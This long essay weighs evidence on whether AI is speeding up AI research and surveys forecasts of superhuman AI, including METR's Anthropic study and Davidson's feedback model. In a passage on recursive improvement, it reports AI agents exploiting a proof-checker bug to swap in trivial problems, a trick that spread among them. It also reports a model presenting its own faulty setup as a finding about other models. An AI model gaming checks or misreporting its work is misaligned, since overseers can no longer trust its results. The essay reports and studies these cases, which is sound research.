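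A shortage of computing power for experiments makes runaway growth harder. Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI that thinks faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies labour by four while computing power stays the same, effort only doubles. The effort added each year is then proportional to the square root of ability, which has the same effect on the feedback as halving *r*. Growth would speed up without limit only if the original *r* were above 2. If cleverer thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra labour eventually adds nothing.

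Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same assumption to infer the speed of a company's researchers from its progress. To double overall progress without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require labour to be four to nine times as productive (the square of that speed-up). Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that labour would now have to be about ten times as productive.

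In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated speed-ups of up to twelve times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. Anthropic also reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a speed-up of more than two times for individual researchers. We can't determine *r* from estimates that range from two to twelve.

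### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

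METR compared how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained points on the company's own index, AECI, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

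Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Such a jump might come from one large increase in computing power, which the company could not repeat every year. Data from the unreleased internal models rule out a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a rise 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before also fits the data well, in which case part of the 1.9 is a one-off gain.

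METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, AI's help raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 under the 1.9 estimate and about 1.3 under the 1.4 estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, according to a passage dprkay quotes from the report, but Anthropic removed its name before publication.

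Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that's right, experiments are not yet holding research back much, but readers can't see the analysis behind the finding. A finding from an outside evaluator with good access deserves some trust, though less than one that others can check.

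METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. Most of the help so far therefore seems to come from AI working with people, and we have little evidence of how research would go without people.

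### Reasoning training as another explanation

nostalgebraist, who found that each company's scores on the public index had doubled their pace only once, attributes both changes to large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's change in 2024, because agents then were too weak to help much. If AI help had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the overall record should now be rising at about four times its original rate, and it isn't.

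Data from Epoch AI supports part of this argument. OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. The record had risen at least as fast in the year before GPT-5. OpenAI's researchers were also using agents heavily by then, so AI help should have sped up their progress too. A supporter of METR's account can answer that most of the help came later, or that OpenAI's trouble with pretraining held its scores down.

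The timing is a weakness in nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its progress sped up. Anthropic may have needed that long to expand the training, but outsiders can't check this. METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main cause of the speedup.

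Both explanations may be partly right. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and help from AI could have kept it going as the easier gains ran out. METR's own account allows for this. The explanations differ more in their predictions. If Anthropic's pace changed only once, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate, or more slowly once reinforcement learning can no longer take a larger share of its computing power. If AI help is the main cause and is still growing, the scores should rise faster and faster. A year of results from both companies would be much better evidence than the single change seen so far.

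### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers what METR's results imply for the feedback between AI and AI research, which he divides into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose 1% more ability gives *x*% more labour, 1% more labour gives *y*% more total effort, and 1% more total effort gives *z*% more ability. The feedback speeds up over time only if *x* · *y* · *z* is above 1. For instance, values of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 give 0.75, which is too weak even though AI's labour grows faster than its ability.

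Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in ability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. The second stage also looks stronger, because a doubling of progress from labour alone would rule out some economists' claim that extra labour makes little difference unless computing power for experiments also grows faster. It wouldn't rule out a shortage of computing power that starts to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The third stage looks slightly stronger because reasoning training gave more progress for the effort than expected.

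Davidson bases the first two updates on METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, the evidence for those two is much weaker, but the evidence for the third is stronger, because progress would then have sped up without much extra labour. Davidson likewise says that anyone who accepts the acceleration has to raise their estimate of at least one stage.

Overall, Davidson thinks it much more likely than before that AI will soon do all AI research, and moderately more likely that progress will then keep speeding up until it produces superintelligence. Whether progress will speed up that far "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

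### What would stop progress and what would only slow it

When one input reaches its limit, the others can continue to grow. Suppose computing power has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that both contribute to progress in proportion to their logarithms. If computing power stopped growing, progress would continue at 44% of its old speed. A time horizon that had doubled every 3.6 months would double about every eight months, and would take 5.4 years instead of 2.4 to grow from 40 hours to 10,000. To restore the old speed, AI would have to make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast, which on Cotra's assumption would take about five times as much research labour.

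This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because researchers found many of those better algorithms by running larger and larger experiments. But computing power is also unlikely to stop growing all at once. A shortage of electricity at one site, chip packaging or new human text would probably reduce its growth or usefulness without ending either. Higher prices for running AI on long tasks would probably have the same effect, although they could keep people from using an ability a model already has.

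Progress would nearly stop only if research effort leveled off. Suppose each year's effort has been equal to half of all the effort before it, and then stays fixed. Doubling the total takes two more years, the next doubling takes four, and the one after that takes eight. If *r* is 1, ability doubles only three times in those 14 years, which would look much like a plateau. Investors could make effort level off by refusing to pay for larger projects, as happened with aircraft after the ramjet, and governments could do it by law. But progress would nearly stop only if AI also failed to supply the missing effort and nobody found a new method that made existing computers much more useful.

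Most of the limits on electricity, chips and money take effect around 2030 or soon after. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches 10,000 hours in 2029, before most of these limits apply. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches that level in 2031, and the last few doublings have to happen while computing power is growing more slowly. Doubters who expect these limits to matter therefore have a stronger case if the recent acceleration is temporary.

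## Whether progress on measured tasks leads to generally superhuman AI

Even a time horizon of 10,000 hours would only measure ability on software tasks that a program can check. Generally superhuman AI would also have to choose research questions, weigh arguments and run organisations at least as well as people do. The usual argument that AI will reach this level has four premises: human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, nothing we know of limits intelligence to that level, people have strong incentives to go beyond it, and methods that succeed in some domains extend to others. Critics have objected to all four, but the results of 2026 are most relevant to the last.

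### Whether machines can reach the human level

People can't necessarily make everything that is physically possible. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. The exact movements of its water over the past ten minutes were possible, since they happened, but engineers may never be able to reproduce them. AI Impacts thinks intelligence is different because building it doesn't seem to require such fine control over matter. Today's AI can also do many human tasks to some degree, such as recognising images and writing. It would be somewhat surprising if matching people at these tasks required methods so different that nobody could find them.

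Some cognitive scientists think they can prove otherwise. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer. They imagine an engineer who has error-free examples of human behaviour in various situations and may use any learning method. The method must find a program under a fixed length that responds acceptably more often than guessing would. They prove that if a method could always do this efficiently, it could also solve problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

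The weak point is the word "always". In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. Learning from some sets of examples is infeasible. If the examples are messages in a good cipher, each paired with its plain text, a short program containing the key would decrypt them all, but no known method could find that program in a reasonable time. However, an AI system only has to learn from human behaviour, and nothing suggests that human behaviour is scrambled like a cipher. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Still, the theorem shows that a short solution can exist and be infeasible to find, so the existence of brains doesn't guarantee that learning from data will match them.

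### Whether the human level is a ceiling

On a few tasks, people already perform about as well as possible. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and an AI could choose lunch from a menu faster or more cheaply, but hardly better. Many other tasks are more like Go, where people turned out to be far from the best possible play. AI Impacts also quotes a speed comparison based on Bostrom's work. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second, about ten million times as often. This shows that hardware can run much faster than neurons, but not that anyone can turn the extra speed into better ideas.

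A model trained on human work can become better than the people who produced it, so the more serious worry that it can't is false in its simplest form. Suppose five experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A model that learns from all five and gives the majority's answer will be right 84% of the time. Models can also learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

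Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of the worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn concepts such as force and causality from text, after people have spent centuries working them out. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If so, today's high scores may show mastery of what people already know, and progress could slow sharply at the edge of that knowledge.

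The thought experiment is a little unfair, because no single person before Newton could have done it either. It took human society many generations of making instruments and running experiments. An AI that could also run experiments might form new concepts, but it would still have to wait for chemicals to react and cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the barrier could limit AI to the pace of experimental science. That would delay superhuman AI in physics or biology, but it matters less in mathematics, where new ideas don't require experiments.

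### Whether people will pay for more than human level

Most of the money in AI may come from doing ordinary work cheaply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Companies could earn a great deal from cheaper computing without improving their best models, and investors might then decide that a much more capable model wasn't worth the cost.

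But in some work, being better than a rival matters more than being cheap. A company whose AI finds 99% of the flaws in its software can still be breached by an attacker whose AI finds the rest. Armies and firms racing for a patent also need to outdo their rivals more than they need to save money. Genewein and colleagues expect competition between states to favour those that adopt the more powerful technology. They also think a bad accident or a public backlash could lead governments to cap progress, so this premise is safest with the condition "if nobody halts the work".

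### Four routes and what could block them

Even if these premises hold, AI still needs a way to get past the human level. Genewein and colleagues discuss the frictions on each of their four routes and what might overcome them.

| Route | Main frictions | What might overcome them |
|---|---|---|
| More scaling | human text, money and electricity run short | text and practice problems made by AI, revenue from AI |
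| A new kind of AI | nobody can predict breakthroughs, and research gets harder as a field matures | AI that helps with the research |
| Collectives of AI systems | copies of one model may add little to each other | specialisation, very fast communication |
| Recursive improvement | experiments take time, and nobody has a good measure of general superhuman ability | better choice of experiments, AI that writes its own tests |

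Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of these frictions would stop progress or only slow it. Progress on one route can also help with the others, so blocking one doesn't block the rest.

Collectives are the route to superhuman AI that requires the least ability from any single model. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of human-level copies, each running much faster than a person, would together amount to artificial superintelligence. This depends on whether the group can recognise a good answer. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain proof. If a program can check proofs, 5,000 copies have a 99% chance of finding one that passes. Without a check, the group has no reliable way to pick a correct proof from the 5,000 attempts.

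Recursive improvement has the same weakness, since AI can't improve itself for long without a way to measure whether each new version is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. The more effort AI puts into passing a test, the more likely it is to find such a flaw.

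*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that self-improving AI would get better at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that growth eventually meets physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary hypothesis needs strong evidence, and finds that its best-known defenders, Bostrom and David Chalmers, do not supply it.

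Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, citing an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but AI companies can copy a program. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Davidson adds that some better algorithms may work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers couldn't discover them by thought alone and would have to wait until someone built the computers.

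Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion are strong, and the evidence from Anthropic is too thin to answer them. The objections are much weaker against the claim that AI will become generally superhuman, which doesn't require progress to accelerate. In chess, steady gains from exponentially growing computing power were enough to take programs past the world champion in 1997 and then far beyond. Steady gains would also be enough for general ability, provided they extend to every kind of intellectual work.

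### What AI did in 2026 when a program could check the answer

AI has made extraordinary progress on checkable tasks, meaning those whose results can be verified quickly and automatically. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problems exactly. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that solutions of certain equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

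Moshkovitz's judgment counts against the idea that models trained on human writing can only rearrange existing human ideas. But the new construction uses concepts mathematicians already had, so it doesn't show that AI could have invented calculus.

AI has improved as fast at computer security. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. As of April, no model before Claude Mythos Preview had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The new test was easier than attacking a well-guarded company, because it had no active defenders and a setup error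 gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, this is a very large improvement within eight months.

Reinforcement learning helps explain why mathematics and programming advanced first, because it requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. If a program can check a proof in one second, 100 computers can check a million attempts in under three hours, whereas an expert who needs half an hour to judge a research plan would need 250 working years to judge a million. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in mathematics and programming.

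AI can lag in a domain for reasons that have nothing to do with judgment, even when the results can be checked. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models saw poorly. Computer use lagged even though a program can often check whether an agent clicked the right button.

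### Tasks that need judgment

In 2026, METR repeatedly found that models were better at solving a problem than at deciding what mattered in it. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on METR's 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

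The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks chosen to test judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that none of the designs was useful to METR's staff. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

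These two tasks matter more than their small scale suggests. Genewein and colleagues propose to fix the lack of good measures by having AI write them, but METR's staff found nothing useful in AI's attempts at this. If a model could score arguments as well as a person can, developers could use it as an automatic check in reinforcement learning to improve how models argue. Training with a model that scores badly would instead produce models whose arguments only look good.

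However, models are improving at these tasks. Newsroom America reports that a year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and that it now rates the newest, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's staff would use. Newsroom America doesn't give the number of designs or the size of the gap in scoring arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

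### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). It graded the results with the rubric it would apply to an employee, where a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or learning a style from examples.

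One failure shows that the models lacked a careful researcher's judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, when it should have suspected its own setup.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models again in November, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which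 is a bad sign for collectives of copies that have to choose among their own answers.

A model that averages 82% may be closer to meeting every rubric item than that score suggests, or further away. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently. At 82% per item, it would meet all ten 14% of the time, but at 95% it would meet them all 60% of the time. A fairly small rise in the average could therefore take a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier items, in which case the remaining ones would take much longer.

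Epoch AI's choice of tasks also partly explains why models failed every one. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain.

### A model that chose better experiments than experts

The best evidence that research judgment is improving comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared models with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The experts and models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill could not decide the result. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of experimental computing power.

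The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold lead over the best human attempts is 1.2 doublings, so on that trend models matched those attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5. If this kind of skill is what people mean by research taste, then one of the last things they expected AI to learn is improving at least as fast as METR's time horizon.

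TasteVal's tasks differ from those at METR and Epoch AI, so its results may not contradict theirs. Measuring efficiency requires a definition of progress, so TasteVal tests whether a model can find a good way to reach a known goal. METR's design task also requires the model to recognise which goal is worth pursuing. Opus 5.5 can be excellent at reaching a known goal but mediocre at recognising a worthwhile one. TasteVal also covers only AI research, which developers have strong reasons to train their models to do. It does show that present methods can succeed at open-ended work even when no program can check each step.

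### What a lasting gap and a temporary lag predict

If the gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its judgment is a temporary lag, its judgment will follow the same path later. Suppose the time horizon in one domain is 40 to 100 times shorter than in another, and both double every 3.6 months. The weaker domain is then always 19 to 24 months behind. If the weaker domain's horizon doubles only every seven months, a 40-fold gap grows to nearly 400-fold in two years, but the weaker domain still keeps improving. AI's judgment would have to level off altogether to keep AI from ever becoming generally superhuman.

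Anyone can check the two hypotheses against events by the end of 2028:

| Test | Temporary lag | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations | METR's staff regularly use AI designs | staff still have to rework nearly all of them |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | models match or beat people | models stay behind except where developers train on similar ratings |
| Epoch AI's tasks of November 2026 | most meet the employee standard | average scores rise, but most tasks still need a person to fix them |
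| Choosing experiments | the lead over experts extends to research with no agreed goal | the lead remains only where someone has set the goal |
| Open problems in mathematics | AI solves many more | AI solves many more |

Both hypotheses predict further success in mathematics, so another famous proof would hardly help us choose between them. The tests have to use the same tasks and standards as in 2026. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might do within a year or two, so AI would still seem to be failing on a new set of tasks even if the lag had closed.

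So far, the changes within a single year suggest that the lag is temporary. Designs for evaluations went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it, models overtook experts at choosing experiments, and Epoch AI handed over its first task. But Naam found slower progress than METR's trend on the tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI, which cover a wider range of real work. Nearly all of this evidence is about research and software, so we can infer little from it about whether AI will learn to negotiate a treaty or manage a hospital, where the results take years to appear and nobody can run the same case twice.

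Matching an ordinary employee would also not make AI superhuman at judgment. People can often recognise work that is better than their own, so their ratings can train a model to surpass them by some margin. But once experts can no longer tell which of two research plans is better, their ratings stop being useful, and the model has to learn from the results of carrying the plans out.

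## What forecasters say and how well they have done

Informed people who study the same evidence give central estimates from 2027 to 2116 for when AI will outdo humans at nearly all work. The estimates differ partly because these people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. When they have been wrong about AI since 2022, progress has usually come sooner than they expected.

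### One survey, two questions, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and Sandkühler, who led the work, published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) knew of no later survey on that scale when they wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND.

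Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

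Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring companies to deploy the machines, but both questions told people to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. A more likely explanation is that "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a judge, with everything the job involves, while "task" makes them picture something small. Even when the definition stays the same, changes in framing can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

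The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in one year, which makes them too unstable to date anything precisely, though both moved towards earlier dates. The 2023 answers are now old, from a time when GPT-4, with a time horizon of a few minutes, was among the best models available.

In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could hold this view and still expect AGI by 2047 through some other method. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, since large-scale training in reasoning was new at the time.

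### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions about AI to the same groups of people every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, not all of them AI researchers: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also asks members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

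Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

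These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%. The chance by 2039 is 20%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying two group medians. By this reading, the experts gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving this century but a less than even chance of arriving by 2050.

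In an earlier wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains the mistake. Suppose every panellist is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "slow". The average answer for "rapid" is then 23%, even though every panellist is certain that most of the panel will choose "slow". The institute has since corrected its wording.

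There is a lot of disagreement behind the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts were far more conservative than the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

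Forecasting platforms, where volunteers post predictions and revise them as news comes in, give earlier dates than either survey. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, one of the largest, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even under definitions that require skill with robots. They also report that the central estimates of prediction markets fall in the 2030s. These forecasts are more up to date than a survey, but they concern whether a system meets the platform's written criteria, which it could do without being able to take over most jobs.

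### Forecasts from explicit models

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group also maintains a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved co-founder Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

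At first the group used METR's time horizon to estimate how much more capable AI had to become to reach this milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They take the speed-up, subtract one, and assume the result doubles at a regular rate. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the figure is 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast and a second makes them three times as fast. This measure is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but programmers may be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

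In November the group changed its forecast sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, so even this group's range extends to both sides of 50%.

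They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | the recent pace continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | the recent trend continues | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | exponential growth | mid-2028 |
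| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | better AI keeps speeding up research | February 2027 |

METR's study of Anthropic influenced the group more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small, unusually fast share of the model's runs. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues were still looking for the error when they published. The result would also be less surprising if Anthropic's overall progress has sped up by less than METR's central estimate. METR would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3, in which case AI would account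 for a speed-up of only about 1.2.

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, with only eight parameters. METR's *Notes* summarise its February 2026 result as 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Because the two models share some assumptions, agreement between their forecasts would count for less than agreement between two separate models. Kwa made this forecast nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, so newer evidence may explain some of the difference between 2032 and 2027.

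### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superhuman AI, but many shorter forecasts have come due. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. On AI, the participants had given low probabilities to what actually happened:

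| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

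The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

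Later forecasts have also often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the panel's second wave, in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. An AI solved the one about fluid flow about a year later, in October 2026. If the 60% is spread as a constant yearly chance, it implies about a 6% chance of success within the first year.

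In the spring 2026 wave, panellists forecast how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests by the end of the year. The best result until then was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. The two medians imply more than one doubling in the last eight months of 2026, then only 1.2 doublings over the next three or four years. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but if task length kept doubling even every seven months from METR's new result, it would reach eight hours early in 2027.

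Specialists in measuring AI have made similar errors. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the forecast in case the trend was speeding up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours.

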